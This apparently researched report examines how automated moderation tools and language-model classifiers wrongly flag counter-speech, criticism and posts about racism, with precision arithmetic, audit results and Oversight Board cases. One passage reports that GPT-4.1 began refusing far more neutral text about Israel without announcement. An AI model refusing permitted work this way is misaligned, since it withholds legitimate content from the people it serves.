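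The word "you" itself caused some of these flags. When Yue and Vance changed "you" to "they" in clearly non-toxic comments deep in a thread, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. This bias is a particular problem for counter-speech, which often addresses the person it opposes, and for criticism addressed to an author.

Haiku flagged replies more often the deeper they were in a thread, while human raters did not, and showing Haiku the parent comment did not fix this. The gap between the two trends was 1.29 percentage points per level without the parent and 1.59 with it. When both the parent and the reply addressed someone, Haiku flagged 36% of non-toxic direct replies to a thread's first comment and 50% of those five or more levels down. The original raters did not see the parent, but seeing it probably would not have led them to agree with these flags. In a subset of the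 comments, raters who saw the parent called 1.2% of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters.

Haiku's prompt asked how toxic a comment was and did not explain how to treat a reply to abuse. An instruction to identify what the reply opposes might help the model make better use of the parent comment. Without that guidance, a model may react to hostility anywhere in its input, which is a serious risk for counter-speech because the parent comment is often hateful.

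### What more context costs

The extra computation is easiest to estimate. In the comparison by Dencker and colleagues, adding the parent message increased the average input from 32 to 84 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). That is 2.6 times as much text for a gain of 0.4 points, and whole threads would need far more.

A platform could save money by fetching the parent comment only when it is likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict from a comment alone whether context would change people's judgement. Clearly more of the 250 comments it selected were context-dependent than in a random sample of 250. But this method may miss remarks that look complete and harmless alone, such as the one about the brick.

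Human labellers also need time to read the context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues noticed that crowd workers tended to ignore it entirely when it included more preceding comments. They then showed only the parent comment and the discussion's title, and made workers read the parent by asking whether it was more or less toxic than the reply. Ljubešić and colleagues found the costs of labelling with and without context comparable, but their trained annotators worked through whole threads in order.

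How much a system intrudes on privacy depends on which facts it uses. If a comment is public, the comment it replies to is already public too. To know that a message is the fiftieth between two accounts, a platform has to count the messages but not necessarily read them. To judge whether those messages were friendly, it would have to read them, including private ones. Wang and colleagues list privacy among the drawbacks of giving annotators more context, along with fatigue and difficulty working at scale. They still suggest that language models could retrieve a user's past interactions when judging a new message.

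They do not test how many new errors that would cause, and people who answer abuse would be especially likely to be wrongly flagged. Suppose a woman regularly objects to racist posts and a classifier has wrongly flagged ten of her replies. If the system treats those flags as evidence of hostile intent, it will be more likely to flag her next reply, which will make her record look worse. Using only confirmed violations would be safer, but the system could still wrongly flag an innocent message from someone who was once abusive.

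Knowing a speaker's identity could prevent some wrong flags on reclaimed slurs, but the platform would have to collect or guess people's ethnicity or sexuality, and a wrong guess would penalise the speakers it was meant to protect. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, annotators were told not to infer the speaker's identity, so they were unsure whether one use of a racial slur was derogatory or reclaimed.

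Relationships are no easier to infer. Two people who have exchanged thousands of messages may be friends who insult each other for fun, or a woman and the former partner who now harasses her. A system that treated a long message history as a sign of friendship would miss the harassment. Wang and colleagues also propose asking users about their purpose before they post, but the harasser could say he was joking.

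## How rare abuse and score thresholds multiply wrong flags

On most platforms, legitimate messages far outnumber abusive ones. Even if a classifier wrongly flags only a small share of the legitimate messages, it can therefore produce more wrong flags than correct ones.

### The effect of prevalence

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on three numbers. They are the prevalence *p* (the share of all messages that are abusive), the detection rate *d* (the share of abusive messages that the classifier flags) and the false positive rate *f*:

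precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are abusive. A classifier that catches 80% of the abuse correctly flags 4,000 messages. If it also flags 2% of the 995,000 legitimate messages, that adds 19,900 wrong flags. Its precision is 4,000 out of 23,900 flags, or about 17%.

The same classifier would look very different on platforms with more or less abuse.

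| Share of messages that are abusive | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

Even if the classifier caught every abusive message at 0.5% prevalence, precision would rise only from 17% to 20%. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.4%.

A high error rate on counter-speech would be hard to see in these totals. If 5,000 of the legitimate messages condemn abuse and the classifier flags 20% of them, as Perspective did in one small test, those errors make up only 1,000 of the 19,900 wrong flags.

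### Moving the threshold

These figures are invented, but they show what usually happens when a platform moves the threshold, using the same million messages.

| Threshold | Abuse caught | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 30% | 0.05% | 1,500 | 498 | 75% |
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 3,000 | 4,975 | 38% |
| Medium | 80% | 2% | 4,000 | 19,900 | 17% |
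| Low | 90% | 5% | 4,500 | 49,750 | 8% |

Each time a platform lowers the score threshold, it adds more wrong flags for every extra abusive message it catches. Going from the very high threshold to the high one adds about three wrong flags per extra abusive message. The next step adds 15, and the last adds 60. A platform that wants to catch slightly more abuse may not realise how many legitimate messages it will also flag.

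Perspective scores do not adjust for how rare toxic messages are on a given platform. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.8 were an accurate probability on that collection, the odds that a comment was toxic would be four to one. On a platform where one message in 200 is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of about one to 50, or a 2% chance. Even a score of 0.99 would mean only a one-in-three chance.

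Raising the threshold also helps some kinds of legitimate speech more than others, because it clears the lowest-scoring messages first. Harsh peer reviews would benefit, since none of the sentences that Luo and colleagues tested scored above 0.32 on Perspective. Replies that quote abuse would benefit much less if they score about as high as the abuse itself. Long quotations can make this worse, because Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a message, according to Hartmann and colleagues' review of the service. A reply that opens with a long quotation and condemns it afterward would be scored on the quotation alone.

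A provider can change how many texts are flagged by retraining its model, even if the threshold stays the same. The same review reports that researchers rescored a large collection of text prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the model without publishing a changelog.

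### One day of Twitter

Researchers usually test classifiers on datasets with far more abuse than a real platform has. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) instead started from every public tweet posted in 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million including retweets, for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*. They drew 45,000 tweets in each of eight languages, including Arabic and Turkish, and another 45,000 from each of India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. They chose two-thirds of each sample at random and weighted the rest towards tweets that had quickly attracted likes, replies or shares.

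Three trained native speakers labelled each of the 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time. "Offensive" meant insulting or profane language that did not target a protected group. In the random language samples, 706 of 240,000 tweets were hateful, or 0.29%. At that prevalence, the classifier in the worked example would have a precision of about 10%.

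The researchers tested up to five popular open classifiers per language, Perspective's identity-attack score, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They compared the scoring models by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a model that ranks every hateful tweet above every non-hateful one. Perspective did best in all eight languages, but its average precision ranged from 0.31 in French to 0.02 in Turkish, which it does not officially support, and was 0.11 in English. No threshold gave both high precision and a high detection rate in any language.

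GPT-5.1 returned only a yes or no, so there was no threshold to adjust. It caught a large share of the hate, but with very low precision. The prompt excluded merely offensive or political posts from hate but included no guidance on posts that quote hate to report or oppose it. A better prompt might have helped, and GPT-5.1 is no longer among the leading models.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on tweets from the same day, found that models did much worse on representative tweets than on ordinary test sets. Their average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic collections and 9.4% on representative tweets. For Perspective in English, the figures were 95.1%, 58.9% and 10.1%. Part of the drop occurs because hateful tweets are rarer in the representative sample. A model that ranked messages at random would have an average precision equal to the share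 of messages that are hateful, so 10% is still far better than chance when fewer than one tweet in 100 is hateful.

Prevalence also depends on how abuse is defined. The *HateDay* annotators could count attacks on political groups as hate, and they labelled 1.0% of German tweets as hateful. The later study used Twitter's narrower policy and found 74 hateful tweets in 30,000, or 0.25%. Up to two-thirds of the hate in the *HateDay* German sample was political, so the narrower definition probably explains most of the difference. A platform that narrows its definition of abuse without retraining its classifier should therefore expect a larger share of its flags to be wrong.

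### What the highest-scoring tweets contained

Tonneau and colleagues examined the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, where a cautious platform would set its threshold. On average, 38% of these tweets were offensive but not hateful. The paper does not give an average for hateful tweets, but its other figures imply that they made up at most roughly 29% of this group. Only about half of all hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%, so the top 0.5% can have contained at most half of them. More than two-thirds of flags would therefore have been wrong even at this strict threshold.

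These numbers imply that offensive language accounted for between 38% and 54% of the wrong flags. An audit of AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch, also points to rude words. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) reports that nearly 73% of AutoMod's wrong flags on one dataset contained profanity.

Some flags on offensive tweets would be correct under a rule against personal attacks. One such tweet in *HateDay* told someone to "stop spewing rubbish" and called him a fool.

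Most of the remaining errors were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, or whose meaning depended on context or spelling. *HateDay* does not report what share were quotations. One example it gives is a tweet asking whether a political scientist had said that Ukrainians were "subhumans". That tweet was among the top scores, which shows that quoted hate on a real platform can be wrongly flagged even at a high threshold, though nobody has counted how often this happens.

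Some of the apparent errors may also be disagreements between people. The annotators agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.50. Of the 423 hateful tweets in one analysis, all three annotators had independently labeled only 103 as hateful. The first author reviewed every tweet that any annotator had marked as hate, which made the labels more consistent but also dependent on one person's reading of the policy.

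### Using scores to order human review

Tonneau and colleagues argue that a platform should still use classifier scores to decide which tweets people review first, because hate speech is concentrated among the highest-scoring tweets, even though most high-scoring tweets are not hateful.

If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, a million tweets include about 2,900 hateful ones. Moderators who read the 32,000 tweets with the highest scores (the top 3.2%) would find roughly 1,470 of these, about half, compared with about 94 if they read 32,000 tweets at random. But 95% of the high-scoring tweets would be legitimate under the hate speech policy, so a system that automatically deleted every high-scoring tweet would remove more than 30,000 permitted tweets to catch those 1,470.

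The researchers propose using both the score and engagement to decide which tweets to read first. About two-thirds of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the 11% with the most engagement accounted for 80% of all engagement with hate. Reading popular tweets first would therefore reduce people's exposure to hate at much lower cost than trying to find every hateful tweet.

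Under this approach, counter-speech that quotes hate and is widely shared would go near the top of the queue, because it would have both a high score and high engagement. The writer would be safe only if the moderator read the whole reply and disregarded the score. Ordering the queue this way would still be much better for her than automatic deletion.

Poor moderation on Twitter probably also has causes other than the classifiers. Five months after the tweets were posted, about 80% of the hateful ones were still online. They were no more likely to be gone than other tweets, while scams and adult material were much more likely to be gone.

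### The audit of five commercial services

Many websites buy moderation instead of building it. *Lost in Moderation*, an audit by Hartmann and colleagues, tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective. The researchers first compared the services' decisions with human labels on four datasets. They then swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences, such as "gay" for "straight", to see how the scores changed. Finally, they estimated how much each word had contributed to a wrong decision and read a sample of the errors.

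The datasets differ considerably. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments from news sites, HateXplain has short posts labelled for hate, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes, and much of ToxiGen is machine-written text about minority groups. This table gives the false positive rates.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |
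| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |

The rate of wrong flags depended about as much on the dataset as on the service. Perspective's rate was 35 times as high on HateXplain as on ToxiGen, where it also missed 75% of the toxic text. Its good result on Civil Comments may overstate how well it works, because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published that dataset. Google's service had the highest rate on every dataset. It flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

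Sentences containing "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with "straight". A difference that large could move a harmless message from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5.

### Why a balanced test does not give real-world precision

Hartmann and colleagues balanced all four datasets, so half of the examples were toxic or hateful. This makes services easier to compare but does not show what share of flags would be correct on a real platform. The next table applies the precision formula to the Civil Comments results, first at the test's prevalence of 50% and then at 0.5%.

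| Service | Toxic comments missed | Precision at 50% | Precision at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 20.9% | 96% | 11% |
| Amazon | 8.1% | 92% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 81% | 2% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 78% | 2% |
| Google | 1.8% | 63% | 1% |

The service that does best on a balanced test can be the worse choice for a platform with little abuse. Amazon was the most accurate on Civil Comments, with 92.2% of its decisions correct, compared with 87.8% for Perspective. But on a platform with little abuse, the share of flags that were correct would be nearly twice as high with Perspective, because its lower false positive rate would matter more than Amazon's better detection of abuse.

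Different thresholds would change these figures, but they could not fix a service whose scores separate toxic from non-toxic comments poorly. Google's service scored a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The second column of precision figures is still only a rough guide, because it assumes that the false positive rate would be the same on a real platform. The researchers kept only comments on which the annotators agreed, which excludes many borderline cases and should make the rate too low. For HateXplain, the rate is probably too high, because the words that cause wrong flags include slurs and group names that are much rarer in ordinary conversation.

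### How strong the finding on counter-speech is

The audit concludes that the services flag too much counter-speech. The evidence comes from its third part, in which two researchers read 928 wrongly flagged texts, a 5% sample from ToxiGen and HateXplain, and sorted them by the apparent reason for the error. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of the errors, depending on the service. The audit's main results cannot support the conclusion because the four datasets do not label counter-speech.

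These are shares of errors, and nobody counted how many harmless texts in the datasets were counter-speech. The table of errors therefore doesn't show whether the services flagged counter-speech more often than other harmless texts. If counter-speech also made up 8% of the harmless texts, the services would have flagged it at about the same rate as the rest. If it made up 1%, they would have flagged it about eight times as often.

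The sorting was also uncertain. The two researchers agreed reasonably well on the reasons (kappa of 0.61), but that figure excludes texts about which either was unsure. They remained unsure about 9% to 17% of each service's errors and thought another 2% to 13% were hateful after all and therefore correctly flagged.

The audit shows that all five services wrongly flagged some counter-speech. HateCheck is better evidence for the claim that they did so disproportionately, because it included a known number of counter-speech replies, but it tested only two commercial services. None of the audit's categories covers harsh criticism of someone's work.

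### Changes since the audit

Hartmann and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2024, so the results describe older versions of the services. OpenAI's current moderation model has the date 26 September 2024 in its name, so it came out after the tests. Perspective is still running but will close on 31 December 2026, and its team says it will not offer users direct migration support. Amazon and Microsoft published neither a version nor a date for the models in the audit, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether those models have changed.

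Repeated testing could detect such changes. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation service and three language models every two weeks. They gave the service Wikipedia text on 421 topics and asked the models to repeat it. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more text about Israel, without an announcement from OpenAI. The test used neutral encyclopaedia text, so it does not measure errors on criticism or counter-speech, but researchers could run a similar test on either.

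### Language models and rare abuse

Platforms that replace these services with language models have the same problem. Human annotators flagged 2.4% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Majumdar and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 flagged between 28% and 55% of those posts, depending on which examples its prompt included. Even if it caught every post the annotators had flagged, its precision would be at most about 9% at the lower rate and 4% at the higher. Examples meant to clarify the policy nearly doubled the number of flags. Google's larger Gemini 3.5 never flagged more than 6% of the posts.

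A model adjusted to flag the right number of messages can still flag many of the wrong ones. Yue and Vance set thresholds so that language models flagged 7.5% of news comments, the same share as human raters. Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models then wrongly flagged only about 5% of the non-toxic comments. Yet their precision, the share of flagged comments that were toxic, was just 37% and 38%, even though toxic comments were far more common in this data than hate speech was on Twitter.

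Very low error rates are difficult to prove with small tests. *SITO* (2026) describes an audit of a commercial safety service that flagged only 1.3% of harmless English texts, although the auditors had deliberately made those texts hard to classify. At 1% prevalence, only 18% to 36% of flags would be correct in the three categories with any wrong flags, including bullying. The service made no wrong flags in three other categories, but each had fewer than 120 harmless examples, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, only about one flag in five would be correct.

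By similar arithmetic, a vendor would need about 750 to 1,000 counter-speech examples with no wrong flags to show a false positive rate below 0.4%. Gligorić and colleagues tested classifiers on about 90 replies to hate, and every classifier flagged some of them.

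## What happens to people whose legitimate speech is flagged

A false positive rate counts every wrong flag equally, but one may delay a comment by ten minutes while another helps get the commenter's account closed. Platforms seldom publish what happened after particular flags. The most detailed records come from people who complained in public and from the Oversight Board's rulings on Meta. Both overrepresent striking cases, so they show what can happen but cannot be used to estimate how often it happens.

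### From a short delay to a strike

Even a brief removal can shrink a writer's audience. In *Your Own Record Will Not Save You*, Illingworth (2026) describes a TikTok video he posted on 15 September about a trend for sinister pictures of the Cat in the Hat outside homes and schools, some made with AI and some carrying threats. He warned that a child cannot tell such a prank from a real threat. TikTok removed the video for violating its guidelines, then restored it a couple of hours later, after he appealed. By then, he says, it had lost its momentum, because a TikTok video gets most of its reach in the first hours. Nobody can check how many people would otherwise have watched it.

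A two-hour delay could do more damage to counter-speech. If a reply to abuse is hidden for that long, most of the people who saw the abuse may never see the reply.

Other removals last longer. In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work in which woven shells form images. The belt was about the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Canada. Its title, "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", quoted the army officer who founded the first federal Indian boarding school in the United States. Facebook removed the post as hate speech the next day. According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision, more than 4,000 people had viewed it by then. Meta restored the post on 27 August, after the Board had taken up the case, but did not tell the artist until 30 September, 34 days later.

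Some removals also come with a strike, a mark against the account that leads to heavier penalties as strikes accumulate. The Oversight Board's *Violence against women* (2023) concerns an Instagram user in Sweden who received two. Her first post carried a woman's account of a violent relationship, a helpline number and a caption saying that "men murder, rape and abuse women". Meta removed it as hate speech against men and gave her a strike, which it reversed after the Board selected the case. In the second post, a video, a woman said she was a man-hater but did not hate all men. Meta removed that too, and the second strike stopped the user from making live videos. An activist who reaches her audience through live video would lose much more from that penalty than from the removal of one post.

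In 2019, Facebook deleted Carolyn Wysinger's post about racism and white men but only threatened to suspend her. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) reports that Facebook warned her of a 72-hour ban if she tried to post it again. Such a warning discourages a writer from testing whether the first decision was a mistake.

Loss of income is plausible but harder to document. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, point out that many influencers and small businesses rely on social media, so removing their posts could cost them money. They present this as a possible harm and do not estimate its size.

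### What the machines did and what people did

Two classifiers together sent the wampum belt post for human review. One rated the content as violating the rules, with fairly low confidence, and the other predicted that many people would see it. No user had reported the post, so without the classifiers it would probably have stayed up. But two human reviewers, one of them on appeal, then judged it to be hate speech, and Meta could not explain why.

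The queue that Tonneau and colleagues recommend, which puts posts with high scores and wide reach first, carries this risk. The artist had put the hateful phrase in quotation marks and written that the work's "sole purpose" was to raise awareness. The Board found that the quotation marks should have made a reviewer look more closely, but Meta's internal guidance to moderators was to lean towards removal when the purpose of quoting hate speech was unclear.

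A classifier also flagged the first Swedish post. Because of a bug, it created two review jobs, and the same two reviewers each ruled against the post in both. One of them ruled against it again on appeal. An automatic check for wrongful removals then sent the post back to both reviewers, who ruled against it again. In total, the post was reviewed seven times, always by one of these two people.

The Board concluded that Meta's guidance made it virtually impossible for those reviewers to reach the right answer. Meta allowed "qualified" statements about a group, such as a description of someone's own experience, but banned statements that attribute a behaviour to most of its members. The caption about men broke that rule when read alone, but Meta eventually agreed that it did not when read with the helpline number and the woman's story. Meta told the Board that it does not ask ordinary reviewers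 to infer intent, because guessing invites bias.

Meta removed the second Swedish post after users reported it, and no classifier appears in the account of the removal. The post is also a less certain false positive, because Meta maintained that calling oneself a man-hater expresses hatred, and some Board members disagreed with the majority's decision to overturn the two removals.

The Oversight Board's *Pro-Navalny protests in Russia* describes a dispute in which a critic of the protests called people who brought their grandparents along "morons". Someone who described themselves as elderly and had attended a protest replied by calling the critic a "cowardly bot". Facebook removed the reply because the critic reported it. Its rule against negative claims about a private person's character applied only if that person complained, so it helped whichever side was readier to report the other.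 Facebook reviewed the protester's appeal within four minutes and upheld the removal. The Board asked Facebook to tell users when a single word is the problem, so that they can post the rest again.

Classifiers and human moderators made the same mistake in other disputes. In an Instagram video, a woman called on Cuban women to protest. A hostile-speech classifier flagged the video after seven days, and a human moderator decided that it was hate speech. The Oversight Board found that a seven-month gap between further rounds of review delayed its removal until February 2023, by which time it had more than 90,000 plays. Gizmodo describes posts about abortion that a similar classifier flagged as hostile. Human moderators judged them to be death threats, and Meta reversed the decisions only after the Board announced it was considering the cases.

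| Post | What drew attention to it | Who judged it a violation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wampum belt | Two classifiers | Two human reviewers | Offline until 27 August; late notice |
| Account of a violent relationship | A classifier | Two human reviewers, seven times in all | Strike, later reversed |
| "Man-hater" video | Users' reports | Meta, with human review on appeal | Strike and no live video |
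| "Cowardly bot" comment | A report by its target | Facebook; no known role for a classifier | Removal of the whole comment |
| Call for protest in Cuba | A classifier | Human reviewers | Removal months later; strike |
| Warning about threats at schools | Unknown | Unknown | A couple of hours offline; lost momentum |

Illingworth says he has no way to find out whether a person ever watched his video. TikTok reports that it automated more than 96% of its video removals in early 2026, so a machine probably made the decision, but that is an inference from an average.

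The Board's cases probably overstate how often human reviewers share responsibility with automated systems for wrongful flags. In most of these cases, the user had first appealed to Meta and a human reviewer had considered the appeal. Meta can also refer cases to the Board, but a post that a machine removed and nobody challenged is unlikely to reach it. Still, the Board has concluded that both human and automated moderators too often flag posts meant to educate people against hatred, as the Jewish news agency JTA (2023) reported when covering a decision about a post that condemned antisemitism.

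### Posts about experiencing racism

Stronger evidence about human error comes from a neighbourhood-based social network in the United States. Lee (2023), in *Won't you be my neighbor?*, a doctoral thesis at Stanford University, used millions of its posts to study whether people who report racial discrimination in their neighbourhood receive the same support as people who share other bad experiences. They did not, and both algorithms and people were more likely to censor the posts about discrimination.

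Lee compared posts about racism with other negative posts that did not involve race, so negativity alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but other differences in wording might. People who report racism often have to name their ethnic group and may quote what was said to them, and classifiers tend to treat both as signs of abuse.

The journal version of the research, published in 2024, tested five moderation algorithms from major online platforms, including the most recent language models at the time. The algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. This result shows how the algorithms judge real posts, not how many posts the network took down. The difference in rates also doesn't prove that every flag was wrong, since a few of the posts may also have insulted a neighbour.

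Human users also flagged these posts disproportionately. They could read the whole story, so few are likely to have mistaken a neighbour's account of racism for racism itself. Some may have felt that the post accused their neighbourhood, or that the subject did not belong there. Replacing the algorithms with human moderators would therefore not be enough to protect these posts, and a new classifier trained on users' reports would reproduce the users' error.

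The harm also extended to onlookers. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who only witnessed this kind of suppression came to think worse of the community and of their own place in it. In Lee's thesis, onlookers also felt more alienated from the platform. A count of wrong flags could therefore understate the damage when hundreds of people notice a removal. However, the experiment measured what people thought and felt, not whether they later posted less or closed their accounts.

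The researchers also tested a remedy by rewording the community guidelines that people read before deciding whether to flag a post. This reduced the silencing of posts about racism by people across the political spectrum. Since the change worked on both liberals and conservatives, the original flags were probably not just a partisan reaction. Rewording guidelines would not help with a conventional classifier, which does not take them as input and would keep flagging the same posts until somebody retrained it.

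### Who bears more of the burden

Surveys suggest that some groups lose more legitimate posts than others. Ungless and colleagues describe earlier research in which Black users, transgender users and conservatives all reported high rates of removal. The conservatives' removed posts had typically broken rules on hate speech or misinformation, whereas Black and transgender users more often reported losing posts that followed the rules and concerned their own experiences. Removal rates alone would not have shown this difference.

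In a survey of 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok, Ungless and colleagues found that marginalised users often felt that the platform censored posts that broke no rule. The questions covered both removal and suppression, in which the platform limits how many people see a post. The survey is better evidence of what users believe than of what TikTok does, because suppression is harder for users to notice than removal. The survey's example of possible suppression was a video with very few views, but this can also happen because people find a video dull. The use of the word "censorship" in the survey may also have influenced the answers.

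Errors in moderating reclaimed slurs also affect the groups that use them. Gay Sonoma reports a case in which Meta's reviewers judged one image from a series rather than the whole post, and the image they removed did not contain the slur.

People who answer abuse may receive more abuse, and a platform may flag their answers. Kaur, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) found that disability advocates in India who questioned prejudiced remarks received abuse and hate speech in return, and that women and LGBTQ+ advocates received more than men. *I Got Flagged for Supposed Bullying* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2024), a study of blind TikTok users, takes its title from a participant who said the supposed bullying was a response to someone's harassment over a disability. The title does not include the reply itself, which could have been anything from a calm objection to an insult.

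Harassers can also get their targets flagged. According to research that Ungless and colleagues cite, organised groups report sex workers and LGBTQ+ people to silence them or get them banned. If a platform counted reports as evidence of abuse, such a group would gain influence as it recruited more people.

More accurate classifiers would not eliminate the whole imbalance. If people use angrier language to discuss racism or domestic violence than to discuss gardening, a program that perfectly enforced a rule against angry language would still remove more posts about racism and domestic violence.

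### Self-censorship, coded spelling and leaving

Self-censorship is hard to study because it leaves no message to count. Hartmann and colleagues conclude from earlier research that excessive moderation reduces participation and, over time, trust, especially among creators from marginalised groups. Lee's experiment suggests something similar. Neither shows how many replies to abuse people choose not to write because they expect to be flagged.

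TikTok users try different wordings to learn what the app removes. Someone who has lost a post may write a slur with an asterisk or replace a group's name with an emoji. These substitutions may keep the post up, but people who search for the original word may not find it, and some readers won't understand the code. The writer may also be avoiding a word that the classifier would have allowed.

Abusers use codes for the same reason. The Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used emojis to compare Black people to monkeys. It also asked Meta to account for coded language in its automated and human moderation. If Meta did this by training classifiers to treat certain emojis as signs of hate, the classifiers might also flag people who use those emojis to describe or condemn abuse.

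Surveys of a platform's current users are a poor way to estimate how many people have left. Ungless and colleagues recruited mostly through a screening question about using TikTok, so people who quit after a wrongful removal would be underrepresented.

A platform could get better evidence by comparing people whose legitimate messages scored just above its flagging threshold with people whose legitimate messages scored just below it. The two sets of messages would be nearly alike, so if the first group later posted less than the second, the flag would be the likely reason.

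### Academics

Evidence about academics is even thinner. The best-known case involves Uju Anya, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2022, as Queen Elizabeth II was dying, Anya tweeted that the queen was the monarch of a "thieving raping genocidal empire" and that she hoped the queen's pain would be excruciating. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos criticised the tweet to his followers. Twitter removed it and later told a journalist that it had broken the company's rules against abusive behaviour.

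Anya's criticism of the empire, which she blamed for the killing and displacement of half her family, was political speech. But her wish for a dying woman to suffer would count as abuse under many platforms' rules, so the removal was not clearly a false positive. She was also writing about a monarch, not a colleague's research, and nothing indicates that a classifier was involved.

The case does show how a moderation decision can become public. A scholar usually posts under her own name, so if a platform announced that her harsh review of a paper was abusive, her employer and future collaborators could read that announcement. The damage could last even if the platform later restored the post. This concern is reasonable, although there is no documented case of this happening to someone who had criticised a piece of scholarship.

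### When abuse stays up

Missed abuse also silences people and can do lasting harm. The Oversight Board considered a Facebook post that mocked a woman's serious physical injury. A user reported it, but it stayed up for nearly two years without a human moderator looking at it. Illingworth's video, by comparison, was unavailable for a couple of hours. In Lebanon, the digital rights group SMEX received 106 cases of content targeting women in the first half of 2026, and it says platforms have become slower to respond to reports of online violence.

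Facebook defended its removal of the "cowardly bot" comment on similar grounds, citing research that people who have experienced harassment are likely to censor themselves. An experiment in Romania, *Exposure to Online Hateful Content and Users' Engagement* (2024), varied the severity of Facebook posts about Roma people to test the effect on users' willingness to act, including by countering the hate. The result is described in the paper's subtitle as "A Silencing Effect". Leaving hate up may therefore reduce counter-speech, as wrongly removing counter-speech does.

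The harm to health may be serious, though its size is uncertain. *Online racism, online mental health engagement, depression, and suicide risk* cites research in which young Black and Asian American adults linked online racism to depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts. It also notes that people who already have such thoughts may spend more time online. Some of the association could therefore come from distress leading to more exposure.

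The groups most exposed to wrong flags do not generally want less moderation either. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), participants saw identical comments and decided whether to ask for their removal. The predicted probability of asking for removal was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men, and 0.33 for lesbian, gay and bisexual people and 0.31 for others. It was 0.39 for Asian participants, 0.35 for Black participants and 0.33 for Hispanic participants, all higher than for white participants. Women and Asian participants wanted more removals even though they did not find the comments more toxic. These answers concern other people's comments, so they do not show that the same participants would accept the removal of their own replies.

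Protecting someone who engages in counter-speech often also protects a target of harassment, because the same woman may be both. If a platform removes her reply and leaves up the message that provoked it, both errors harm her.

For other speech, the balance depends heavily on the penalty. In the invented example of a platform with a million messages, lowering the threshold from very high to high added about three wrong flags for each extra abusive message caught. If a wrong flag delays a message by ten minutes, many people would accept that to catch a threat. If it adds a strike to the user's account, about three innocent users would move closer to suspension for each extra abusive message caught.

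## Changing labels, training data and instructions

Raising the threshold protects legitimate speech but lets more abuse through. A platform can try to avoid that trade-off by changing what the classifier predicts, the examples it learns from or the instructions it receives. Some of these changes help the classifier tell abuse from criticism and counter-speech, but others only make it more lenient, as raising the threshold would.

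### Separate labels for target, tone and act

A single toxicity score may not distinguish "This paper is garbage" from "You are garbage". The alternative is to predict several labels: what the hostile words attack (the target), how harsh they are (the tone), and whether the writer is asserting them, reporting them or making a threat (the act). A fixed rule then turns the labels into a decision. For a harassment policy, the rule could work like this:

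1. If the writer reports someone else's hostile words and rejects them, set those words aside and judge the rest of the message.
2. If the remaining words attack only a work, a claim or someone's conduct, do not flag the message.
3. If they threaten a person or demean a group, flag it.
4. If they insult a person, flag it, unless he had just abused someone and the platform allows insults in reply.
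5. If any answer is unclear, send the message to a moderator.

| Message | Act | Target | Tone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This paper is worthless. It has no control group." | Asserts | The work | Harsh | No flag |
| "Someone just told her 'Go home, X'. Nobody here should put up with that." | Reports the slur and rejects it | Conduct | Firm | No flag |
| "You're a moron", in reply to "Go home, X" | Asserts | A person | Insulting | Depends on the platform's policy on provoked insults |

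The rule ignores tone, but a journal could use the tone label to enforce a separate ban on sarcasm.

The rule has a loophole for messages that demean a group while appearing to be about a paper, such as "This paper is what happens when immigrants do science." A program that looked for only one target would clear this message, so the target label has to cover everyone and everything a message attacks.

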